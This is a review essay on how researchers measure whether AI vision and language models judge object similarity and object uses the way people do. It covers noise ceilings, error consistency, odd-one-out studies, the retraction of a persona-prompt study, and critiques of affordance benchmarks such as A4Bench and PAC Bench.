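Suppose a model gets 70% on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, and people get 90%. The model is 20 points above chance and people are 40 points above it, so the model's score is 20/40 = 0.5, halfway between chance and human performance. If each question had four options instead, chance would be 25%, and the same percentages would give 45/65, or about 0.69.

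The score can fall below zero. On the ten conflict items, the system that goes only by looks gets (0 − 50)/(90 − 50) = −1.25, again assuming people get 90%. The score can also go above one, and it becomes unstable when people do little better than chance. If people got 55% on a yes-or-no test, a model that got 60% would score 2, which mostly shows that the test is bad.

The human figure needs care because many questions about objects can only be scored against other people's answers. If ten people split evenly on whether a toy hammer is a hammer, either answer agrees with only half of them. If they split seven to three on another object, the best answer agrees with 70%. The average of these maximum agreement rates over the whole test is one version of the noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach given how much people disagree.

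*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested whether 19 models could identify the object that mattered most to the meaning of a scene, as judged from people's descriptions. The models scored between 57% and 65%. One group of people matched another only 73% of the time, so the best model was eight points behind people, compared with 35 points behind a perfect score.

For ratings, researchers usually calculate an upper and a lower limit for the ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The upper limit is how well the average of everyone's rankings predicts each person's rankings. The lower limit is the same measure with the person being predicted left out of the average.

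The upper limit is too high because each person's own answers, including any random ones, are part of the average that predicts them. If n people all answer at random, the expected correlation is about 1/√n. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) confirms this with brain recordings from 61 people. Before a picture appeared, when the recordings could contain no information about it, the upper limit was still 0.128 and the lower limit was 0.000.

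Readers also need to know how a "share of the ceiling" was calculated, because the figure depends on the method. In the same brain study, the best vision model reached 51% of the ceiling's lower limit, but accounted for 21% of the reliable variation after a different correction for noise. Both figures are correct, and a news report could use either.

When people answer in their own words, there may be no percentage to correct. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compares free descriptions by turning each one into an embedding, then scales the distance between a model's description and the human ones by how much the human descriptions vary. A model counts as human-like if it differs from people no more than they differ from each other.

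### Equal scores with different errors

Two systems that each get 80% may fail on completely different objects. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure called error consistency to detect this. For two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of items on which they would agree by chance, both right or both wrong, is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The measure, written κ, compares the observed share with the expected one:

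κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If a person and a model each get 80 of 100 objects right, chance alone would make them both right on 0.64 of the objects and both wrong on 0.04, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they fail on the same 20 objects, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they have no failures in common, they agree on only 60 and κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25, although their accuracy is the same as before.

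Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to image-recognition networks. Some of their pictures were visual conflict items, with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. On these pictures and on line drawings, agreement between people and networks was close to chance, while people agreed with one another well beyond chance, and networks agreed with each other even more. Those networks are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

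Two systems that work differently can still have high error consistency, because both may fail on the same hard cases. The measure is also uninformative when a model makes no errors. A low value is not always a fault, since a robot need not copy human mistakes such as functional fixedness.

### When a difference is only noise

Many comparisons of stated uses assume that if two answers share few words, the model has understood the object differently. Farzulla (2026) made this assumption in an early version of *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* and withdrew the resulting claims in September 2026.

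In the original study, a vision-language model listed objects and their uses for 479 photographs under seven prompts. Some prompts gave the model a persona, such as a chef, a security professional, a child or a wheelchair user. Others described a situation, such as an urgent need to survive. Farzulla measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across the two. The average overlap was 0.095, and Farzulla concluded that more than 90% of the description of a scene depended on context.

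The raw data showed that the program mistakenly gave an overlap of zero to every comparison that included an empty list of objects, because an empty list shares no words with anything. This affected 2,037 of 9,244 comparisons, or 22%. Of 3,213 readable answers, 363 contained an empty list, and 307 of these came from the chef prompt. An empty list may have been a good answer if the prompt asked for cooking equipment and the photograph showed none.

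Excluding the empty answers raises the average overlap to 0.121. That is still low, so the mistake accounts for only a small part of the apparent effect. But the corrected figure can't show how much a persona changes the purpose a model assigns to an object, because the measure treats "couch" and "sofa" as unrelated and the prompts asked for different sorts of object.

The blanks affected another finding more. Farzulla had reported a hidden dimension in the answers, named the "Culinary Manifold", that belonged almost entirely to the chef. About two thirds of the chef answers in that analysis were blank, and every blank has the same embedding. When Farzulla used only photographs with seven non-empty answers, the chef's share of the dimension fell from 0.985 to 0.373, on a scale from zero to one.

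Farzulla then ran a better experiment, showing 48 new photographs to two models, Qwen3.5-9B and a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Under each of four personas, the models had to name exactly three visible objects and give one use for each. Farzulla worded the question in two ways and ran each version with two random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices as it writes, so each model gave 16 answers per photograph. The main analysis kept only the photographs with 16 usable answers, 37 for Qwen and 32 for LLaVA.

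| What differed between two answers | Qwen: average distance | LLaVA: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |
| Photograph | 0.861 | 0.859 |

The distances are between embeddings of the answers, and a distance of zero means that the embeddings point in the same direction. For Qwen, a new persona changed the answer slightly more than a new seed did. The difference between persona and wording was 0.0146, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0003 to 0.0295, which includes zero, so there may be no real difference. For LLaVA, a new persona changed the answer less than asking again did. The large distances between answers about different photographs show that both models were at least responding to the pictures.

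The new experiment is small and has no human answers to compare with, and nobody checked whether the stated uses were possible. Farzulla also withdrew the earlier human comparison because nobody could reproduce it from the released code. Still, the new experiment sets a useful standard for all tests of stated uses by showing that researchers first need to know how much a model's answers vary between runs. If a model's answer for the tin can is holding pencils on one run and holding paint on the next, a person's answer of holding flowers is not yet evidence that the model has a different concept.

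### Can anyone verify physical reasoning?

Some researchers doubt that present tests of robots can show anything about understanding. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can verify that vision-language-action models reason physically. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Carrying out an instruction takes two abilities. The system must work out what the objects are and what the person wants, and it must choose movements that suit physical properties such as weight and friction.
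2. Vision-language models learn from still images and text. These do not contain the consequences of actions, so they cannot teach the physical properties.
3. Developers of vision-language-action models nevertheless assume that knowledge of the first sort is enough to choose good movements.
4. The usual measure of a robot's performance is its rate of success on whole tasks, which does not separate the two abilities.
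5. So better success rates do not show that the models reason physically.

The first premise is reasonable for many cases. For example, a full mug and an empty one are the same kind of object but need different handling. The premise fits functional concepts less well, because whether the candle can hold water is both a physical fact and part of understanding a request for something to drink from.

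Chen and colleagues' second premise, that no amount of such data could help "in principle", is too strong. People write that lead is heavy and foam is light, so a model that recognises a material can make a fair guess at an object's weight. Neither a model nor a person can tell by looking whether a mug with a lid is empty or full, but the wax in the candle is visible.

Chen and colleagues admit that developers don't necessarily state the assumption in the third premise. The RT-2 team blamed the limits of its robot's physical skills on the range of its robot data, so it evidently did not think web knowledge was enough.

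The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Chen and colleagues support well. A robot may succeed because it understood the request, because it moves well, or because the test resembles its training. Researchers often call an object new when it is missing from the robot data, though the model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of it from the web. The usual tests also include only tasks that the robot can do, so they can't show whether it has lost the ability to recognise an impossible request.

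The best reply is to score the two abilities separately, as some researchers already do. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested policies on 50 simulated tasks and reported an intention score, which records whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point. A fine-tuned version of π₀ approached the correct object in 84.5% of trials, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. Most failures therefore came after the robot had approached the correct object, which we couldn't tell from the success rate alone.

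Chen and colleagues object that splitting a task into stages shows where a robot failed but not why. The objection has some force, because a gripper that reaches the mug and misses the handle may have moved badly, or the policy may not have learned what a handle is for. The intention score also has the weakness that conflict items are meant to expose. When the table holds only the objects named in the instruction, a policy can approach the right one with little understanding. Fang and colleagues made some tasks harder by adding misleading objects, such as an orange next to a box of orange juice. On instructions that needed common sense, the same π₀ model had an intention score of 89.5% without misleading objects and 38.9% with them.

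The argument is sound as an objection to relying on success rates, but it does not show that verification is impossible. Chen and colleagues largely concede this, since they propose tests that would work. An experimenter can change the request while keeping the objects fixed, or change an object's weight or surface while keeping the request fixed. They also suggest asking for "the heavier cup". If two lidded mugs look identical but one is full and the other empty, a photograph can't show which is heavier, so a robot that reliably brings the full one must have found out by lifting them.

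## Whether models judge objects similar in the way people do

People need only a few seconds to judge which objects are alike, so psychologists have collected millions of these judgements. Several research groups have since asked AI models the same questions and found considerable agreement with people's answers. But much of this agreement concerns what kind of thing an object is, and a model could match people in this way with little information about what objects are for.

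### The odd-one-out task

A person sees three objects and, without being told what to compare, picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Most of the studies below use THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects that includes animals and foods as well as artifacts. Martin Hebart and colleagues published 4.7 million choices made by 12,340 people online, which cover only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three.

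A chatbot can answer the question in words. For a network that only processes images, researchers work out the choice from its internal activity:

1. They run the three images through the network and record the list of numbers that one of its last layers produces for each.
2. For each pair of images, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. This sum is the dot product.
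3. They treat the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, which leaves the third object as the odd one out.

Real lists can contain thousands of numbers. Suppose that a network has only two for each object, and that they happen to have clear meanings:

| Object | Looks like a mug | Holds a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 3 | 2 |
| Can | 1 | 2 |
| Candle | 3 | 0 |

The three dot products are:

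- mug and can: 3×1 + 2×2 = 7
- mug and candle: 3×3 + 2×0 = 9
- can and candle: 1×3 + 2×0 = 3

The mug and the candle have the largest, so the can is the odd one out. A common formula turns the sums into probabilities:

P(mug and candle) = e⁹ / (e⁷ + e⁹ + e³) ≈ 0.88

The mug and the can get most of the remaining 0.12.

Researchers can't read such numbers directly from a person's head, so they infer them from people's choices. A program gives each object a list of random numbers, uses them to predict the choices, and adjusts them to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It allows no negative numbers and pushes most of the others towards zero. The result is a sparse embedding, in which a few properties describe each object. Each position in the list is called a dimension. The program is given no descriptions of the objects, so researchers look at the objects that score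 highest on each dimension and give the dimension a name, such as "food-related" or "round".

### Two chatbots and 4.7 million choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million choices from each of two models to match the human data. GPT-3.5 received a name and short definition of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Both models are now very old, but no one seems to have repeated the study on this scale with newer ones.

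The researchers fitted a 66-dimensional embedding to each model's choices, because earlier work had found 66 dimensions for people.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its own held-out choices that the embedding predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for that prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely matched a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
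| Dimensions needed to account for choices about one object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The first row shows how well each embedding summarises the choices of the system it came from, with 33.3% expected by chance. It doesn't measure whether the models agreed with people. The third row is better evidence of agreement, though a "close match" there means only a correlation above 0.4.

Du and colleagues also used 48 objects for which they had choices on every possible triplet. They calculated how often each system grouped each pair of objects together, then correlated the results with the human ones. For Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model, the correlation was 0.70 for its answers but only 0.42 for the internal activity of the part that processes images. So a model's answers can match human judgments much more closely than its image features do.

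The models and people shared dimensions for broad categories such as animals, food and technology. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, which the models lacked. In one triplet, people chose by the colour red, while GPT-3.5 chose by whether the objects were protective. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to focus on colour, it chose the same object as people, so at least in that case it had the colour information but had weighted it differently.

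The comparison with brain data used scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. For each small region of the brain, the researchers checked whether scenes that produced similar activity were also close together in an embedding. GPT-3.5's embedding matched the brain data about 60% as well as the human embedding did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. The match was strongest in regions that respond to places, bodies and faces. These results are evidence about vision in general, but they have little bearing on whether Gemini had learned functional facts, such as that a tin can holds water.

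### How many dimensions concern use

Du and colleagues sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic and mixed. "Semantic" covers both what kind of thing an object is and what it is used for, so dimensions for insects and for containers both count as semantic. The figures below are a rough count, based on their full list of labels, of the dimensions that concern use. They include a label only if it names something people do with the objects or a purpose the objects serve, and they leave out food, drink, clothing and furniture.

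| System | Dimensions about use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 of 66 | sitting, standing and lying; measurement; containers |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 14 of 66 | hand tools; medical care; sports equipment |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 of 66 | fastening and stabilizing; protection; hairdressing |

Someone else could easily get a different total, because each label is only one interpretation of a list of objects. Counting clothing and home appliances would raise all three totals, or nearly all. But only a minority of the human dimensions would still be about use, which fits Dilkina and Lambon Ralph's finding that functional features produce fewer and flatter groups than perceptual ones.

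GPT-3.5's higher total doesn't mean it gave use more weight than people did. The models split categories more finely. For example, GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for ball sports, board games and general amusement, while people had one for sports and playing. The questions given to GPT-3.5 also included definitions from WordNet, Google or Wikipedia. Definitions of artifacts often state what the object is for, which may have led GPT-3.5 to give use more weight.

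Some of the human labels combine use with appearance, such as "tools/elongated" and "seeing-related/small/round". A "tools/elongated" dimension could reflect what tools do, or just the long, thin shape many of them share. The odd-one-out choices can't distinguish between these explanations, because long, thin tools score highly either way.

People had a dimension for sitting, standing and lying, which is close to Gibson's idea of a surface that affords support. Neither model had a dimension with a similar label, although both had one for furniture or furnishings. A furniture dimension would group a chair with a wardrobe, whereas a seating dimension would group it with a park bench and perhaps a horse. A single label is weak evidence, but this kind of difference matters for a robot that has to find a guest somewhere to sit.

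### Image networks rely more on looks

People used more visual information than the two chatbots, but less than networks trained to classify images. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the human choices with those of VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects through it and used the dot-product method to generate 20 million choices.

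The embedding for the network had 70 dimensions and the one for people had 68. Two raters who didn't know which embedding each dimension came from labelled it as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. For example, one of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but cages and wire mesh also scored highly on it, presumably because the network had learned from many photographs of animals behind bars.

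Mahner and colleagues then removed dimensions one at a time to find which ones determined each choice. In a sizable share of cases, the network and people gave the same answer based on different dimensions. This makes it much harder to infer from agreement that a network has learned functional concepts.

VGG-16 dates from 2014, so the researchers repeated the ratings for ResNet50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. All four relied more on visual dimensions than people did, but the bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. *Language modulates vision* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared CLIP with MoCo, which learned from images alone, and ResNet-50, which learned from labelled images. Agreement with people's choices in the THINGS data was lowest for MoCo and highest for CLIP.

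So language seems to bring image networks' similarity judgments closer to people's. But none of these networks is newer than 2021, and CLIP may have learned more from captions about what kind of thing an object is than about what it is used for.

### What goes with human-like judgements in language models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 openly available models on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two named objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned the answers into an embedding, then rotated, scaled and shifted it to fit the human embedding as closely as possible. The score was

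R² = 1 − (squared distance left over / total squared variation in the human embedding)

A perfect fit scores 1.

Instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Models with wider internal layers also scored higher, as did models that could accept longer inputs. Larger models did better on average, but the number of parameters did not further help predict scores once the analysis accounted for the other features.

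Instruction tuning may improve a model's concepts or just its ability to take the test. A model without it has learned to continue text and may not try to answer the question. Studdiford and colleagues found that scores also correlated with performance on a separate test of following instructions, at 0.68, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. The study is also correlational, because nobody trained the same model with and without each feature.

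Two comparisons give reason for caution about what the score measures. GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than any of the 77, scored below some of them. FastText, a set of word embeddings much simpler than any of the language models, scored notably high. It learns from which words occur near each other, similar to the counting method in Kennington's example. If that is enough to produce a similarity structure close to the human one, a high score is weak evidence of deeper knowledge of objects.

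Models agreed with people more on inanimate categories such as containers and furniture than on animals and food. The scores measure only how similarly models and people arranged the objects within each category. The arrangement of containers could depend on size or material just as easily as on use, so the higher agreement does not establish that the models succeeded with functional categories.

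### Senses, movement and the effect of images

Researchers can also ask about particular properties instead of overall similarity. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. "Grounding" means connecting words to experience of the world through the senses and the body. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or how concrete something is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience something by smelling it. Five were motor scales for how much people experience something through actions of the hand and arm, the foot and leg, or another part of the body.

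The researchers compared each model with individual people, and people with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which a model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement among themselves.

| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, 7 scales | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
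| Sensory, 6 scales | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor, 5 scales | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on the motor scales. People may rarely describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The first explanation would also apply to many affordances.

The motor scales are closer to affordances than anything in the odd-one-out studies, but they measure which part of the body an action involves, not what the action achieves. A key and a screwdriver should both get high ratings for the hand, so a model could match people's ratings perfectly without representing which of the two opens a door.

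To estimate the effect of images, the researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In both pairs, the newer model had gained more on the scales that were more closely related to vision in the human ratings. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's. Touch was among the closely related scales, which makes sense because people can often guess from a photograph whether something is rough.

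But images can't be the whole explanation. Taste showed one of the largest improvements in the comparison with individual people. The gap between the model and people on that scale fell from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Taste has almost no relation to vision in the human ratings, so something else about GPT-4 must have helped. The companies changed much more than the images between one model and the next, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate.

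Other studies found less benefit from images. Studdiford and colleagues found that models trained on images agreed with people no better than text-only models, and slightly worse once the analysis controlled for other differences. Their sample contained few image-trained models, and the questions used only words, so the result may be weak evidence about what a model learns from pictures. *Aligned Machine* (2026) reports agreement rates with people of 0.57 to 0.69 for text embedding models and 0.522 to 0.565 for multimodal ones. Images probably help a model judge visual properties, but there is little evidence that they reliably make its overall similarity judgments more like people's. None of these comparisons separates similarity in how objects are used from other kinds of similarity.

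### Training vision models on human judgements

If a model's similarity judgements differ from people's, developers can train it on the human ones. The best-known attempt is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. The human data cover only 1,854 images, which is too few to retrain a large vision model, so the researchers used them to build a teacher:

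1. They took a vision model and learned a simple transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, that made its odd-one-out choices resemble those of people. It also reproduced how divided people were likely to be on each triplet.
2. They applied this teacher to more than a million photographs from another collection and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar images.
3. They made 10 million new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher judge them.
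4. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on held-out THINGS data, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%. The researchers also collected a new set of human judgements, called Levels, with separate triplets for broad and fine distinctions. When the three objects came from very different categories, the original models matched 36% to 57% of the human answers, and after the training they matched 66% to 69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time. The models could exceed that figure because the researchers scored them against the majority answer, which is more stable than any one person's.

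Before the training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The trained models also classified images from a single example better in 32 of 40 tests, and did better on unusual photographs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on Levels as the better vision models had before the training, and clearly worse than the trained ones.

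The training improved how the models organize kinds of objects, but it's less clear that it helps them group objects by use, and it could even make that harder. It moved images from different broad categories further apart, which is right for lizards and fruit, but functional categories often cross those boundaries. For instance, people ride both horses and bicycles, and learning to represent animals and vehicles as very different may make it harder for a model to group the two. Muttenthaler and colleagues list as a limitation that their models ignore context in similarity judgements, and a person's purpose is an important part of that context.

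A more recent method might be easier to focus on what objects are used for. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal models directly on the 66 human dimensions. This brought the models closer to people's similarity judgements and brain scans, and they remained competitive on standard tests. About 11 of the dimensions concern use, so developers could in principle give those extra weight.

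### The trouble with overall similarity

Overall similarity mixes kind, looks and use, so a high score in any of these studies need not show that a model has functional concepts. Psychologists raised the underlying problem decades ago. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgements depend on context, and Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a distance-based model can fit those judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context.

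In the example above, the mug went with the candle, but changing only the importance of looks can pair it with the can instead. Multiplying the contribution of looks by a weight w makes the dot product 9w for the mug and the candle and 3w + 4 for the mug and the can, so the mug goes with the can when w is below two thirds. A thirsty person presumably makes w very small. The usual odd-one-out question doesn't mention a purpose, so it measures the weights people use when they have no particular one in mind.

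Choosing triplets at random makes the problem worse, because people can often judge them without considering what the objects are used for. *VICE* (2022), which presents one of the methods for fitting the embeddings, illustrates the task with a suit, a flamingo and a car. Most people would probably pick the flamingo as the odd one out because the other two are artifacts, without needing to think about wearing or driving.

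If use decided one triplet in 20 (an invented figure), and a model guessed on those triplets but matched people as well as possible on the rest, it would lose little. With a ceiling of about 67% and a chance level of about 33%, it would lose 34 points on a twentieth of the test, or 1.7 points overall. The AligNet teacher, a good model by these standards, fell five points short of the ceiling, so on these assumptions a model could ignore use completely and still beat it. Use would have to decide about three times as many triplets before the loss exceeded the teacher's shortfall.

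Dimensions for fastening and protection emerged from GPT-3.5's similarity choices although nobody asked about use. GPT-3.5 was given no pictures, so it can't have formed these dimensions from how the objects look in photographs. This suggests that language models learn something about the established functions of common objects, although the definitions in the questions may have supplied part of that knowledge. Established function is also the easier half of the problem, and no dimension in the list shows that a model would group an empty can with a mug when someone needs a drink.

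A model that agrees closely with people on one task also may not do so on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested people and the language models of the time on the same 30 items, using both similarity questions and lists of features. People's answers implied much the same structure in both tasks, but the models' answers did not. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found a related problem in newer vision models. It tested 45 of them on several tasks that involve grouping parts of an image, and the models' rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four made errors that matched people's as closely as people's errors match each other's.

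The objection therefore defeats the inference from overall similarity to functional concepts, but the odd-one-out task could still serve as a test. Experimenters could include conflict items and score them separately, much as Levels separates broad distinctions from fine ones. They could also ask about each triplet twice, once telling the model to consider looks and once telling it to consider use. GPT-3.5 changed its answer when told to focus on colour, which suggests that models can respond to such instructions. For the mug, the can and the candle, the odd one out should be the can when the model considers looks and the candle when it considers use. For a mug, a teacup and a brick, it should be the brick both times.

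## Whether models can say what an object can be used for

Several research groups have asked models directly what objects can be used for, rather than which objects are alike. A model can answer by recognising a mug and recalling that mugs are for drinking, or by inferring that someone could drink from an object because it is hollow, watertight and light enough to lift. Recall is enough for the established functions of common objects, but a robot needs inference for objects and uses that nobody has written about.

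Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, do not separate recall from inference. They are also hard to compare because researchers define the task differently, label objects inconsistently and often leave out details of their methods (Apicella, Xompero and Cavallaro, 2026, *Reproducible Multimodal Affordance Prediction*).

### Two thousand questions about photographs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, put 2,000 questions about pictures to 17 vision-language models and to people. They call the test A4Bench. Of the questions, 1,282 are about what an object's own shape, size and material make possible. The other 718 are about affordances that are harder to see or that vary with circumstances:

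- 187 involve misleading looks, such as a pillow that resembles a fire hydrant.
- 210 involve time, such as fresh concrete that people can walk on only after it has cured.
- 118 involve culture, such as a thumbs-up, which means approval in some places and hails a taxi in others.
- 203 involve the individual, such as a stroller that seats an infant but not an adult.

Wang and colleagues replaced the names of objects with "this object", so a model had to recognise each one from its picture. In one question, the object is evidently a magnetic compass, and the options are roughly these:

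- A. It shows direction.
- B. It measures time precisely.
- C. It is essential for finding the way in the wilderness.
- D. It draws accurate circles.
- E. It is a small device that works by the Earth's magnetic field.

The article gives no answer key for this question, but A, C and E look right. D describes the other kind of compass, so it may mislead a model that relies on the name. E describes how the object works rather than what it can be used for.

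Neither the models nor the people knew how many options were correct. The main score is exact match, which gives credit only for ticking every correct option and no wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct options ticked | Wrong options ticked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, D, E | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 |

A model that leaves out the magnetic field gets the same score as one that takes the compass for a clock.

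The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored 18.05%. The people scored between 81.25% and 85.34%, and random guessing 5.55%. The gap is much smaller if each option counts separately. On that measure Gemini judged about 60% of the options correctly, the best person 93% and random guessing 52%. With five options and independent mistakes, those rates would give exact-match scores of

- 0.60⁵ ≈ 8% for the model
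- 0.93⁵ ≈ 70% for the person

So exact match can widen a 33-point gap to 62 points. Both real scores are higher than these, probably because mistakes cluster in the harder questions and some questions have only two possible answers.

Even when each option is scored separately, Gemini did not do much better than guessing. Its main fault was ticking too few options. About 68% of the options it ticked were correct, but it ticked only 39% of the correct options, compared with 58% for random ticking. The models may have answered as if each question had a single right answer, as in most multiple-choice tests. People saw sample questions before they started and the models did not, so some of the gap between them probably reflects familiarity with the format.

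The relational account of affordances holds that an object is a seat only for a particular body, so the questions about individuals matter most to it. Models scored between 1% and 12% on these questions, while people scored between 76% and 82%. But random guessing also scored lower on them (0.05%) than on questions about an object's own properties (1.8%). This suggests that the questions about individuals have more answer options, which makes an exact match harder. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that bodies are especially difficult for models.

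### Pillows that look like fire hydrants

The misleading items are the most direct test in any of these benchmarks of whether a model can distinguish what an object looks like from what it is for. The hydrant-shaped pillow and the mug-shaped candle each have an outline that suggests one use and a material that shows another. Another item is a phone case that looks like a slipper.

The last column of the table uses the chance-corrected score, with the best person's result as the human figure.

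| | Exact match on misleading items | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.9% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest model | 46.0% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 67.4% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, the highest model | 69.5% | 0.58 |
| People | 84.0% to 87.2% | 0.92 to 1 |

Guessing does well here, presumably because most of these items are yes-or-no questions.

Models do worse than people on questions about deceptive objects, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with them. But the scores don't show that these objects are a particular weakness. Gemini's chance-corrected score on questions about an object's own properties was only 0.15. Comparing that with its score on the deceptive items isn't quite fair, because those are yes-or-no questions, which give a model only one chance to make a mistake. Still, the deceptive items raised the models' totals. They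 make up 9% of the test but supplied 126 of Gemini's 361 correct answers. Without them, its overall score would fall from 18% to 13%.

Sixteen of the 17 models scored well above chance, so they probably relied on something besides overall resemblance, such as fabric texture. But a model biased toward "no" would also score well if "no" is usually correct, and Wang and colleagues report no separate score for the matching ordinary objects, such as real fire hydrants.

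Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average on the rest of the benchmark but the worst score on this part. It may have been guessing, or recognised some of the disguises and been misled by others.

### Questions that a model had already failed

The comparison between models and people has a more serious problem. To make the test hard, Wang and colleagues had experts revise each question until a model got it wrong, with no similar step for people.

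This procedure can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model and a person each answer 800 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the experimenter keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong, the model scores 0% on them and the person scores about 80%.

The effect in A4Bench must be weaker than this, because the experts rewrote questions instead of just discarding the easy ones, and a question that one model gets wrong may not stump the other 16. But the published scores don't show how much of the 67-point gap between the best model and the best person comes from the selection.

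The results still show that, in early 2025, experts could write many questions about uses that people mostly answered correctly and leading models mostly did not. People's high scores show that the revised questions were not simply confusing. But the results don't show that those models would have misjudged four out of five objects in an ordinary kitchen. If the experts also revised the misleading items in this way, the models' 60% to 70% on them is probably an underestimate. All 17 models are now out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

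### Naming one use and naming them all

*PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) had models name an object's uses without a list of options, as people usually have to. It gave them the names of 115 kinds of household object and asked for everything that someone could use each one for or do with it. A language model then compared each answer with a list of uses that a person had written, checking whether the answer contained at least one use from the list and whether it contained all of them.

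Models almost never named the full set. Even on the easier measure, average scores ranged from 5% for Grok Vision Beta to 41% for Llama 4 Scout.

These scores are suspiciously low. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got no credit for a book, a bottle or a backpack, yet both models very likely mentioned reading when asked for everything one can do with a book. Probably either the list didn't include reading or the checking model rejected a sensible answer.

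The lists are a weak standard. As Gundawar and colleagues explain, one annotator wrote the list for each kind of object, with at most three uses. For a chair, the uses were sitting on it, climbing on it and putting things on it. A model is not penalized for adding that a chair can hold a door shut, but it fails the stricter test if it mentions sitting and climbing and omits putting things on the chair. The annotators were also inconsistent, as the two most common labels in the set are "Hold" and "Holding".

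Gundawar and colleagues leave to future work whether a second person would reproduce the first person's list. Without that measure of human agreement (a noise ceiling), the near-zero scores can't show that models can identify fewer uses than people can.

The averages are also sensitive to individual objects, because every category counts equally however few objects it contains. The category for musical instruments seems to contain only an organ, which accounts for almost six of Llama 4 Scout's 41 points.

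Part of the benchmark uses pictures of tabletop scenes with a humanoid robot, taken from the front and from the side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named at least one listed use in 3% of the scenes when given the front picture, 59% when given the side picture, and 12% when given both. Moving the camera doesn't change what an object can be used for, so these differences must come from how the model recognised the objects or from the scoring.

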